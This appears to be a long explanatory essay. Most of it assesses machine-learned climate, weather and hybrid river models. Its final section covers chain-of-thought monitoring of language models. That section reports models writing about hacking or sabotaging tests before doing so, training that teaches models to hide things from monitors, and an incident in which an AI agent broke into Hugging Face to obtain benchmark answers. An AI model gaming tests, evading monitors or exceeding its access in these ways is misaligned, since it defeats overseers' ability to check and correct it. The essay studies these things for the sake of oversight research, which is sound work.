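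By 2026 several groups had built models in which machine learning simulates all or most of the atmosphere for decades. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them under common rules that limited training to ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, although one model, DLESyM, was trained on data from 1983 to mid-2016. Each model simulated 1979 to 2024, given the observed ocean temperatures and sea ice. The groups also ran their models with the whole ocean surface warmed by 2 °C and by 4 °C.

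The rules left out carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises steadily from year to year, so a network can infer the year from it and memorize when particular events happened, such as a strong El Niño.

In the historical runs, most of the learned models matched ERA5's average climate more closely than GFDL-CM4, the physical model included for comparison. That isn't a fair contest, since nobody had fitted GFDL-CM4 directly to ERA5, but it does show that the learned models can simulate a familiar climate well. When the oceans warmed by 4 °C, they disagreed with one another about the basic response:

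| Model | Air temperature over land |
|---|---|
| GFDL-CM4 (physical) | Warmed more than over the ocean |
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Fairly close to GFDL-CM4 |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Warmed, but without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Cooled |

(The eighth model, NeuralGCM, is a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD.)

Cooling over land is implausible when the oceans are 4 °C warmer. Part of the cause may be how the models fill in ocean temperatures over land. cBottle-1.3 used a constant 17 °C at every land point, even in the warmed runs, so its input was a warm ocean around unchanged land. DLESyM's land points took their values from the nearest seas and warmed with them, which may have helped. But the ArchesWeather models also used constant values and didn't cool, so this can't be the whole explanation.

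NeuralGCM calculates large-scale air movement with physical equations and uses a neural network for the rest. DLESyM has no such equations and still came fairly close to GFDL-CM4. A model therefore did not need physical equations to pass this test, but only one of the purely learned models passed, which is little reason to trust them in general.

### Right trends for the wrong reasons

A model can also match the warming of recent decades without responding correctly to its causes. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) examined trends from 1981 to 2014 in the same learned models. Land warmed by 0.96 °C in ERA5. Most simulations by physical models showed warming of between 0.63 and 1.06 °C, while those by the learned models ranged from cooling of 0.28 °C to warming of 1.18 °C.

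They also ran ACE2-ERA5, an earlier version of one of these models that does take carbon dioxide as an input. It reproduced the warming over land. When they held carbon dioxide constant but kept the observed rise in ocean temperature, the land warming disappeared. Physical models run with carbon dioxide and other outside influences held fixed still produced about two thirds of their land warming, 0.60 out of 0.90 °C, because a warmer ocean warms the land. The land warming in ACE2-ERA5 therefore depended on the carbon dioxide input, whereas in physical models it comes mainly from the ocean.

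The Great Lakes LSTM made the same kind of mistake with temperature and sunlight, which also rose together in its training data. The models without carbon dioxide as an input probably made the opposite mistake. Most of them simulated a cooling stratosphere. Carbon dioxide and ozone loss have caused that cooling in reality, but neither was an input, and the models had apparently learned to associate the cooling with warmer oceans.

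The machine-learned model cBottle-1.3 seems to have memorized part of the historical record. High above the equator, the wind reverses direction roughly every 14 months, in a cycle that ocean temperatures don't drive. The model reproduced this cycle with a correlation of 0.98 for 1980 to 2014, but the correlation was −0.1 for 2015 to 2024, after its training data ended. It had presumably learned to recognize the date from the pattern of ocean temperatures. The historical score alone would have looked like a remarkable success, since none of the other learned models produced a regular cycle.

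Physical models did worse on some trends, such as warming in the upper tropical atmosphere, which they overestimated by almost a factor of two. Several learned models came closer. Both kinds of model greatly underestimated a change in summer winds over Europe, which is surprising for the learned models because their training data included the full change. Baxter and colleagues suggest that training for low global error can hide regional errors.

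### Record heat in weather forecasts

Weather forecasts can be tested against real events. AI weather models, which some services now run beside physical ones, regularly have to forecast temperatures higher than any in their training data for that place. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that these models underestimated how often records are broken and by how much, and that physical models did better. Later work the same year challenged that conclusion.

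The dispute is about what a single forecast represents. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39 °C, which is below the record despite a 50% chance of breaking it. Many AI weather models learn to make averaged forecasts like this. A single run of a physical model instead gives one possible outcome, such as 42 °C. The physical run therefore has an advantage if the two are compared only on days when a record was broken.

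*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that together give probabilities. The paper defines a record as any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

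For forecasts made three days ahead, the AI ensembles' probabilities for record heat were 24% and 21% more accurate than ECMWF's, by a standard score. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the better AI ensemble. A simple statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected forecasts predicted too many records.

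The size of the AI advantage depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. That estimate and ERA5 agreed on fewer than half of their records, and against ERA5 the physical ensemble sometimes did better. At 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles were ahead again, though their advantage shrank to 10% and 7% for forecasts three days ahead.

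*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for single forecasts by estimating how much useful information they contained. The AI model GraphCast beat ECMWF's high-resolution forecast on every variable, type of record and forecast length in the comparison.

These results are good evidence that AI weather models don't break down as soon as a local record is broken. They are much weaker evidence about a climate 4 °C warmer. A temperature of 40 °C was new to London in July 2022, but a network trained on global data has many examples of it from other places. A forecast also starts from an atmosphere that is already unusually hot, whereas a climate model has to produce the warmth itself. Wessel and colleagues tested one variable in one year, so their results don't show whether AI models can forecast unprecedented rainfall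 or tropical cyclones.

### Linear scaling and the missing reference

For some purposes a much simpler model is enough. A climate emulator estimates what a climate model would predict for a given path of emissions, without running the model. One old method, pattern scaling, assumes that the climate of each place changes in proportion to the global average temperature. If a town warms by 1.5 °C for each degree of global warming, it warms by 3 °C for two degrees.

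*The Impact of Internal Variability on Benchmarking Deep Learning Climate Emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025) compared a linear method of this kind with ClimaX, a network with about 100 million weights. The linear method was more accurate on three of the four variables in a standard benchmark, including temperature and rainfall. One reason was that the benchmark averaged only three simulations for each emissions path, which left random variation that deep networks could fit. With averages of 50 simulations, a deep network did better on rainfall, but the linear method still did better on temperature. For temperature, as in the land-surface comparison of 2015, the more legible method was also more accurate.

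An emulator is built to copy a climate model, so it makes sense to score it against one. Other machine-learned models are also compared with climate models when simulating a warmer world, because there is nothing better to use. Henn and colleagues state that their warmed runs have no definitive ground truth, and they had only one physical model for comparison at 4 °C. Physical models can disagree substantially about warming, as the standard and corrected versions of CESM2 do, so a response that looks plausible compared with one may look wrong compared with another.

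Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of reference model. Land has warmed faster than the ocean in recent decades, and physical theory explains why, so a learned model that cools the land under a warmer ocean is wrong. A model that gets the direction of a change right but differs from the reference model on its size is much harder to judge. Researchers could check CESM2 against evidence from the last ice age, but AIMIP's first phase includes no climate from the distant past. If a learned model predicted the size of future warming effects better than GFDL-CM4, this comparison would show only that the two models differed.

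## Experiments on hybrid models: whether the legible part does the work

A hybrid river model would be both accurate and legible if its readable stores determined the flow it predicts. Its accuracy scores can't show whether they do, because the neural network that controls the stores may be doing most of the predicting. Researchers in Germany tested this by giving the network a structure that hydrologists would reject.

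### How a network runs a bucket model

With a bucket model, a hydrologist can trace a flood to soil that was already wet or to thawing snow, but an LSTM outputs only a flow. In *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022) hoped to keep such explanations while matching the LSTM's accuracy. In their hybrid, an LSTM uses the weather and a description of the catchment to set the parameters of HBV, a bucket model, which then calculates the flow.

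Nobody knows the correct parameter values, so the network can't learn from examples of them. Instead, training traces the error in the predicted flow back through HBV's equations to the network's weights.

Feng and colleagues modified HBV by adding an evaporation parameter and running 16 copies side by side. In their most accurate version, only two parameters changed from day to day: the new one and $\beta$, which controls how much water the soil passes on. These are the scores on 671 American catchments:

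| Model | Median NSE |
|---|---|
| Original HBV, constant parameters set by a network | 0.628 |
| Modified HBV, constant parameters set by a network | 0.694 |
| Modified HBV, two parameters changing daily | 0.715 |
| LSTM | 0.72 |

Changing HBV's structure gained 0.066, and letting parameters vary daily added only another 0.021. The daily values of $\beta$ also followed a sensible pattern, falling from October to early spring so that the same rain produced more runoff as water built up in the catchment. Feng and colleagues suggest that the network's changes to $\beta$ made up for a gap in HBV's structure, which has no link between deep groundwater and fast runoff. They warn that a hybrid with too many daily parameters might become just another kind of LSTM.

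### A nonsensical structure that predicts well

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested this warning on 669 British catchments by letting an LSTM set all eight parameters of their five-store model every day. The network can affect the flow only through these parameters, and each must stay within a fixed range. The network's output $o$ for a parameter becomes

$$\theta = \theta_{min} + \frac{\theta_{max} - \theta_{min}}{1 + e^{-o}}$$

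so an output of 0 gives the middle of the range, and large positive or negative outputs give values near its ends.

These limits leave the network a lot of freedom. In a hybrid with a single store, whose outflow is $S/k$, the network might set $k$ each day to anything between 1 and 500. If the store holds 100 mm, the network can release anything from 0.2 to 100 mm. Setting $k$ to 50 gives a flow of 2 mm, and setting it to 10 gives 10 mm. Conservation limits the network over longer periods, because the store can't release the same water twice. But the network also sets a second parameter, which scales evaporation by anything from 0 to 1.5, so it has some control over the total as well.

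Acuña Espinoza and colleagues built this single-store hybrid, and another using the absurd structure in which rain reaches the deep baseflow store first. They also calibrated each structure without a network, using constant parameters:

| Structure | Median NSE alone | Median NSE with the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, five stores | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single store | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Nonsensical | 0.51 | 0.80 |
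| None (plain LSTM) | | 0.87 |

The sensible structure was clearly the best when the models ran without the network. Once the network was added, a single store did better than five, and the nonsensical hybrid beat the standard model alone in 60% of the catchments. The nonsensical hybrid might have scored higher with wider parameter limits, because the network was emptying the first two stores about as fast as the limits allowed. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues therefore warn against using hybrid scores to decide which structure is right.

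The standard model has no parts to represent reservoirs and water withdrawals, which might have lowered its score. But it still scored lower than both hybrids on 60 nearly natural catchments, with 0.76 alone compared with 0.82 for the nonsensical hybrid and 0.87 for the standard hybrid.

The structure restricted the network in some places. The standard hybrid scored below zero in 44 catchments, compared with three for the plain LSTM. Most of those 44 were also among the worst catchments for the standard model alone, which suggests that their weather data is faulty in ways that a model that conserves water can't correct.

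A peer reviewer suggested an even simpler hybrid, in which the network multiplies each day's rain by a coefficient. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues replied that this would very likely match the LSTM's accuracy but explain nothing. They were probably wrong about the accuracy, because without at least one store to hold water between storms, the hybrid would predict zero flow on every dry day. In the same reply, they accepted that their single-store hybrid "behaves as a LSTM variant" and provides no extra information about the catchment.

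### Plausible values inside the wrong model

One supposed advantage of a hybrid is that it also estimates quantities it was never trained on, such as soil moisture. The correlations with ERA5-Land soil moisture cast doubt on this, because they were nearly equal for the standard hybrid (0.86) and the nonsensical one (0.85), and the single store was close behind at 0.82. The standard model without a network also reached 0.86, so adding the LSTM improved the predicted flow but not the soil moisture estimate.

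The referee objected that correlation is a weak test for anything with a yearly cycle, such as British soil moisture. Suppose a shared seasonal cycle accounts for 85% of the variance in each of two records and the rest is unrelated noise. Their correlation would be 0.85, even though neither record contains any information about the other's unusual days. Comparing the records after subtracting the average seasonal cycle would be a stricter test.

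The evidence from the American hybrid has similar limits. Its evaporation estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with satellite-based estimates, compared with 0.79 for the original HBV, but evaporation is strongly seasonal, so both correlations may partly reflect the seasonal cycle. Its estimates of baseflow, the slow contribution from underground, had a correlation of 0.75 with figures that hydrologists had derived from river flow. The hybrid had also learned to predict river flow, so this was not an independent check.

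Hybrid models can also agree with one another for reasons unrelated to the data. Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues studied a hybrid model of the global water and carbon cycles in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026). They trained it on total evaporation, which includes the water that plants release, but not on the plants' share. When they trained ten copies from different random weights, the spread in that share was only 0.03, so the value looked well determined.

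They then trained ten copies to give different estimates of the plants' share, adjusting each training step to preserve the fit to observations. The spread rose to 0.49, and every copy still fitted the test data better than the worst ordinarily trained copy. This is equifinality in a hybrid model, and ordinary training had hidden it because each run gave nearly the same estimate. The experiment covers only one model and one quantity, but it shows that agreement among retrained copies can be very misleading.

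### Measuring the network's contribution with entropy

If the prescribed structure is right, constant parameters should be enough and the network should have almost nothing to do. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues turned this idea into a test by measuring how much the network's values vary. Their measure is entropy:

$$H = -\int p(x)\,\ln p(x)\,dx$$

Here $p(x)$ describes how often the value $x$ occurs. For a value spread evenly over a range of width $w$, the entropy is $\ln w$. It is 0 for a width of 1, −2.3 for a width of 0.1 and −4.6 for a width of 0.01, so lower entropy means less variation.

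The first experiment used artificial flow records from a single store with an outflow of $S^{1.2}/24$, so the correct answer was known. When the hybrid contained this formula, the network kept the parameters almost constant and recovered the values 1.2 and 24. When an unnecessary threshold was added, the network set it to zero.

When the hybrid instead contained a linear store, with an outflow of $S/k$, the network had to keep changing $k$ to reproduce the true outflow. The required $k$ is $24/S^{0.2}$, which is 15.1 when the store holds 10 mm and 9.6 when it holds 100 mm. All of these hybrids matched the flow almost perfectly, so their NSE scores couldn't be used to tell which structure was right. The entropy of their parameters, however, showed that the linear store was wrong.

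Adding a parameter that hardly varies lowers the total entropy, which makes models with different numbers of parameters hard to compare. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM cells' outputs instead, with a plain LSTM as the baseline. A helpful structure should lower the entropy below that baseline. In the artificial tests, the correct structure lowered it, while the linear stores raised it.

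On real British rivers, the plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of 671 catchments. Its median entropy was −151, compared with −128 for the nonsensical hybrid, −113 for the standard hybrid and −111 for the single-store hybrid. The standard hybrid had the lowest entropy in only eight catchments. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues concluded that the prescribed structures usually made prediction harder.

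That conclusion is less certain than the artificial tests suggest. Among the hybrids, the nonsensical one had the lowest median entropy, apparently because the network could easily reshape it. Low entropy can therefore mean either that a structure is right or that it is easy for the network to override.

Entropy also depends on the size of the numbers. Halving all 64 cell outputs and doubling the weights that use them would leave the predictions unchanged but lower the entropy by 64 × ln 2, or about 44, which is more than the gap between the plain LSTM and any of the hybrids. The outputs all lie between −1 and 1, but different networks may use different parts of that range. Looking directly at the stores gives clearer evidence.

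### Stores that the network bypassed

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues plotted the level of every store in one British catchment. In the nonsensical hybrid, the deep store stayed almost constant. The network also bypassed the soil store, by making its capacity $S_{max}$ rise and fall with the stored amount $S$. The fraction of incoming water that passes through the soil store is $(S/S_{max})^\beta$, so all of it passes through when the two are equal. This left roughly a single store with a delay, which makes much more physical sense than the original structure.

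The network also bypassed part of the sensible structure, leaving the baseflow store unused and sending most of the water through the fast-flow store. The standard model had already predicted this river well without a network, and the hybrid's predicted flow looked much the same. A hydrologist who checked only the flow would have believed the baseflow store was supplying the river in dry weather. The corresponding problem in a chain of thought is text that doesn't reflect the reasoning behind the answer.

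In *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) call it "risky at best" to claim that a hybrid is interpretable because of the structure its designers prescribed. The British tests support that warning, but they don't show how often a network bypasses a sensible store. The detailed plots cover one catchment, which the researchers chose because all the hybrids performed about equally well there.

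People who looked for the bypass could at least see it, because the hybrid has a named baseflow store, which a plain LSTM lacks. Anyone can plot the store's level, so a hydrologist can notice when it stops doing anything.

### What the structure still contributes

A network can also use a sound structure much as its designers intended. Across the 669 British catchments, soil moisture in the standard hybrid had a median correlation of 0.96 with soil moisture in the same model without a network. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues concluded that daily parameters only partly compromise the model's physical meaning. The soil store receives rain and loses water to evaporation, so it may behave normally even when the network bypasses the stores below it. This correlation is therefore better evidence about the soil than about the baseflow.

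Changes in the parameters can also be a warning sign. In one catchment, the soil's capacity and $\beta$ rose in dry seasons and fell in wet ones, which is easy to explain physically. In another, most parameters changed sharply from day to day, and the hybrid's NSE was 0.90, compared with 0.73 for the standard model. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute the rapid changes to the network compensating for processes missing from the model.

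The stores can also affect predictions in ways that ordinary scores don't show. In the Swiss storm experiments, for instance, a hybrid's predicted flow kept rising with the rain after the LSTM's had leveled off. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such responses with 37 physical checks using artificial weather. A hybrid version of HBV passed all three of the main water-balance checks that applied to it, as well as the checks for extreme rain and warming, but it failed six others. For example, adding rain lowered its predicted flow at a later time, and supplying the same weather hourly instead of daily changed its total runoff by an amount equal to 12% of the rainfall.

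The plain LSTM predicted only flow, so Li and colleagues could apply just 11 of the checks to it, and it failed six. They ran the checks mostly on an invented catchment, where a model may go wrong because the inputs differ from its training data. In an early trial of the hybrid, filling in one missing input differently changed two of the results.

Another design builds conservation into the network's own units. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026) reports that such models can match or beat an LSTM where they represent the important processes, although the LSTM is more consistent across catchments. Li and colleagues tested one such network at five points in its training. All five versions conserved water, but each failed other checks, from two for an early version to six for a much later one. The same architecture can therefore behave more or less physically depending on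 how long it trains.

### Soil moisture from a plain LSTM

A hybrid isn't the only way to get soil moisture from a model trained on river flow. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, used a linear regression as their probe, to estimate soil moisture from a plain LSTM's cell states:

$$\hat{s}_t = b + \sum_j w_j\, c_{j,t}$$

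They fitted one set of weights $w_j$ and one constant $b$ for all 669 British catchments. The median correlation with ERA5-Land was 0.85 for the top 7 cm of soil, 0.90 and 0.89 for the next two layers, and 0.77 below one meter. The standard hybrid's best correlation was 0.86, so the plain LSTM did slightly better on the quantity that was supposed to justify adding the buckets.

The comparison favors the probe because it was trained on ERA5-Land, while the hybrid received no soil-moisture data. Most of the probe's advantage came from catchments where the hybrid did badly, probably because of faulty rainfall data.

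To check that the probe wasn't finding a coincidence, Lees and colleagues mismatched the catchments and shifted the records in time. The correlations fell in both cases, so the cell states contain information about a particular place and date. But any running memory of local rain and evaporation would pass these checks. The checks also don't show that the LSTM uses soil moisture to calculate flow in the way a hydrologist would.

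A probe also requires someone to know what to look for. When Lees and colleagues trained a snow probe on all the catchments, it found nothing, because only 33 of them get much snow. When they trained it on those 33 alone, with the LSTM unchanged, it reached a correlation of 0.84. In unusually wet or dry catchments, the soil probe tracked rises and falls correctly but around the wrong average until the researchers gave each catchment its own constant. A hybrid model, by contrast, outputs soil moisture directly in millimeters of water.

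### Constant parameters

The tests that exposed these bypasses mostly used hybrids in which every parameter can change daily. A network that sets constant parameters is much less able to bypass the legible part. It can still make a store useless by setting an extreme value, but it can't make the store drain faster on the day of a flood and slower the next day.

When Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let the network change only $\beta$ and kept the standard model's other seven parameters constant, the predictions were only slightly better than with all eight constant. In that model, most of the hybrid's extra accuracy depended on letting the network adjust more of the parameters each day.

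Better structures reduce that dependence. Feng and colleagues lost only 0.021 in median NSE by keeping all the parameters of their modified HBV constant. Xia's CaRT+, whose network also sets constant parameters, came within about 0.01 of the LSTM on rivers with flow records. A modeler can therefore prevent daily overrides while losing little accuracy, if the structure predicts well without them. The constant values may still be wrong, as in any calibrated model, but a hydrologist can test them because they don't change from day to day.

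## What monitorable AI costs and what monitoring gains

A language model's chain of thought can be readable without being how the model gets its answers, like the baseflow store that the neural network bypassed. This is least likely on tasks the model can't do without writing down the steps. How much a model has to write depends partly on its size and design, so a developer can make it easier to monitor by choosing a size or design that requires more writing, but the model will then need more computing or be less capable.

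### When a model has to write

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass text upward through a fixed stack of layers and produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each layer can use what lower layers have computed for the current token and earlier ones. Results from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a token that the model outputs and then takes as input.

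Suppose a model has three layers, each layer can do one step of a problem, and the problem has seven steps that each depend on the one before. The model can do three steps, write down the result, do three more, write that down, and do the last step. Without the two notes, it could not get past step three. Real layers do far more complicated work, but Korbak and colleagues base their working-memory argument on this limit.

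People also have to be able to understand the notes. They usually can, because a language model first learns to predict human writing and mostly keeps using words as people do. The design doesn't guarantee this, and a model could in principle use ordinary words to mean something different.

The reasoning text is also informative because developers mostly reward reasoning models for correct final answers and leave the reasoning ungraded. A plan that training would penalize in an answer can therefore still appear in the reasoning. Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in tests before doing so. Developers have also learned from the reasoning that a test was faulty, or that a model had recognized it as a test.

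Korbak and colleagues argue that this access is worth preserving because the most severe harms probably require long planning, which a model would have to write down. They leave open whether that is always true. A system that controls something important could do great damage through an action that takes hardly any reasoning.

They also warn that ordinary development decisions could make the text less useful. Much more training on final answers alone could let it drift away from normal English. Grading the reasoning itself, perhaps to make it shorter or more polite, could produce text that looks acceptable but no longer reflects how the model reached its decision. They recommend that developers measure monitorability and consider it when choosing what to release, for example by going back to an earlier version if it fell during training. But they would accept a small loss of monitorability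 if supervising the reasoning made a model behave much better.

### A smaller model that writes more

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes an experiment on what developers give up to make a model easier to monitor. Researchers trained a family of models, using about 100 times as much computing for the largest as for the smallest, and gave them all the same further training in mathematics, science and coding. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much it writes before answering. They compared how easy the models were to monitor when they scored equally well on hard tests.

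In general, a small model that wrote out a lot of reasoning was easier to monitor than an equally capable large model that wrote little. A large model does more calculation for each token, which gives it more opportunity to reason internally. An operator can make monitoring easier by replacing a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at higher effort. Capability stays similar, but the smaller model uses more computing in total. OpenAI calls this extra computing a monitorability tax.

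The computing needed for an answer is roughly the number of weights in the model multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion weights needs 10,000. Counting weights in billions, the large model uses 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units of computing and the small one uses 20 × 10,000 = 200,000, so the small model's answer is easier to monitor but takes twice as much computing.

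The operator could instead use those 200,000 units to run the large model, which could then write 2,000 tokens and would probably score a little higher. The small model uses no more computing than that, but is slightly less capable. OpenAI also calls this loss of capability a monitorability tax, and describes it as a small loss for a large gain in monitorability.

OpenAI did not count waiting time, which could matter because a model writes its tokens one after another. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so chance may explain some of the differences. The tests also resembled the training tasks, so the small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work, much as river models can score alike in ordinary years but differ in a changed climate.

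A smaller model also has to be able to do the job. If only the largest model at full effort can solve a problem, a smaller one will fail however much it writes, so insisting on the more monitorable model leaves the problem unsolved.

Extra training may be another way to make reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that is informative about the model's final output. Suppose a reader initially considers "yes" and "no" equally likely. Reasoning that makes the answer certain carries one bit of information about it, while reasoning that fits both answers equally well carries none.

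The method improved monitorability in all three models it was tested on. Earlier training had made these models harder to monitor by compressing their reasoning, teaching them to hide things from a monitor, or using artificial documents. However, reasoning can reveal what a model will answer without revealing why. The method also puts direct training pressure on the chain of thought, which developers have reason to be careful about.

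### Reasoning without text

A developer who relies on written reasoning may also give up the extra speed and capability of a model that doesn't need it. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information to the next step, while an internal state of 4,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, could carry up to 64,000 bits. Researchers have built experimental models that feed such a state back into the network without turning it into a token.

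Other designs, called looped transformers, pass the state through the same layers several times before writing a token. In the seven-step example, three passes through three layers would allow nine steps, so the model could finish without writing any notes.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) suggests that competition may push developers toward models that reason in internal states instead of written text, because these could be more efficient and capable. Nobody has confirmed that a leading commercial model has made this change. In September 2026, press reports said that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a looped transformer but kept its chain of thought. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed claims that a new technique may have made the model's reasoning less transparent. The company said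 that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but not by design.

A model can also come to need less text for its reasoning without a new design. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and 14 colleagues at OpenAI (2026) connect the ability to reason without text to perplexity, a measure that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4.

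Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training could do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes in architecture had the same effect. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. If the connection holds, a developer who wants to limit unwritten reasoning may have to use a model that is worse at predicting text, and so give up some general progress in AI.

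Some researchers try to make the network itself readable. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others and a person can trace some of the calculations. These are small research models that need far more computing than ordinary networks of the same ability. Korbak and colleagues write that methods for interpreting a network's internals still need breakthroughs before developers can rely on them to oversee AI systems.

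### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

To measure the benefit of reading a model's reasoning, OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types:

- *Intervention*: researchers change something about a task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect that the change affected the model's behavior.
- *Process*: a problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
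- *Outcome*: researchers can check a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

The main score is the share of real cases that a monitor flags, multiplied by the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and leaves alone 80% of the others scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0.

In almost every setting, monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. Giving the monitor more compute also helped more when it could read the reasoning. The benefit was uneven, however, and monitorability was very low in one test of whether a model's reasoning revealed that it was trying to please the user.

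OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions about its behavior after it had answered, such as whether it had used a hint. Reading the model's reasoning about the follow-up question improved monitoring, especially when the model had originally written little. Reading only its reply helped less, so the reasoning contained information missing from the reply. An operator could limit the extra computing by using this method only on suspicious cases.

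A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It scores 0.89, but in 10,000 actions it will raise about 100 false alarms and catch an average of 0.9 harmful actions. Korbak and colleagues note that such a monitor may still be useful if the response to an alarm is minor, such as having the model try again.

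The monitor also has to be running. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark test. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught this, but it wasn't running at the time. Mills quotes a researcher who investigated the incident as saying that AI agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs.)

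A monitor that reads an AI's reasoning can rely on it too heavily. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

### Scoring legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers a check that is easier to run and works even when there is no misbehavior to detect. A language model grades each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on *legibility* and again on *coverage*. Legibility measures only whether the user could follow the text, even if the reasoning is confused. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer.

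| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unintelligible, or in another language | No necessary steps |
| 1 | Small pieces make sense | A few relevant steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense | Several important steps missing |
| 3 | Mostly clear, with some difficult phrases | Most steps present |
| 4 | Easy to follow throughout | All steps present |

The researchers grade only hard problems, because the model may not need the text to solve an easy one and could write a justification after settling on an answer. They also grade only correct answers, because a model that fails a hard problem may write confused text, and the score would then partly measure ability instead of openness.

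To test the grader, they damaged good chains of thought in known ways. Encoding the text or translating it into an invented language lowered the legibility score, and deleting important steps lowered the coverage score. They then graded five models from 2025, converting the scores to percentages:

| Model | Legibility (%) | Coverage (%) | Answers with incomplete reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
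| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 | 2.1 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 1.9 to 7.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 | 3.3 to 13.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 | 4.7 to 18.9 |

The last column shows the share of answers that could have incomplete texts, given the average coverage scores. For Qwen3, the share would be 4.7% if every incomplete text contained none of the necessary steps, and 18.9% if every incomplete text fell only one point short. A small omission in many answers may be much less serious for a monitor than missing reasoning in a few, but it may be much more serious if the omitted step is the incriminating one.

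Coverage also doesn't show that the model used the steps it wrote. A model can write a complete argument for the right answer even if it found that answer another way. The researchers present the scores as a measure of how open a model is by default, and say developers still need tests with models that try to avoid detection.

### Five conditions for monitoring

Davies and Bearman put these measurements into a chain of five conditions. If an early condition fails, the later ones no longer matter. For each, they recommend one disclosure, chosen from 21 candidates for how informative and practical it would be. They then checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026:

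| Condition | Recommended disclosure | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons in text and needs to | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture | Some gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to raw reasoning under agreed terms |
| People can read the text | Average legibility from 0 to 4 | All three reported on legibility; Google DeepMind used this kind of score |
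| The text reflects the actual computation | Results from several types of faithfulness test | Anthropic and OpenAI reported some tests, but nobody reported a full set |
| A monitor catches harmful behavior | Share of harmful behavior that it misses | All three reported results, from different tests |
| The reasoning helps the monitor | Results with actions only, reasoning only, and both | All three reported comparisons, using different methods |

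A model's written reasoning can be misleading in different ways, so researchers need several tests to check whether it is faithful. For example, a model may reach an answer first and then write a justification. Researchers can test for this by adding a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the cue appears in the reasoning.

Writing may also give a model time to calculate even though the words don't describe the calculation. Researchers check for this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether performance falls, as it should if the words matter. Finally, the exact choice of words may carry hidden information, in which case rewording the text while keeping its apparent meaning should make the model do worse.

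The last condition can fail for a good reason, namely that monitors have become just as effective by watching actions alone. Developers then have less need to preserve readable reasoning, and Davies and Bearman say that developers should reconsider how much priority to give it.

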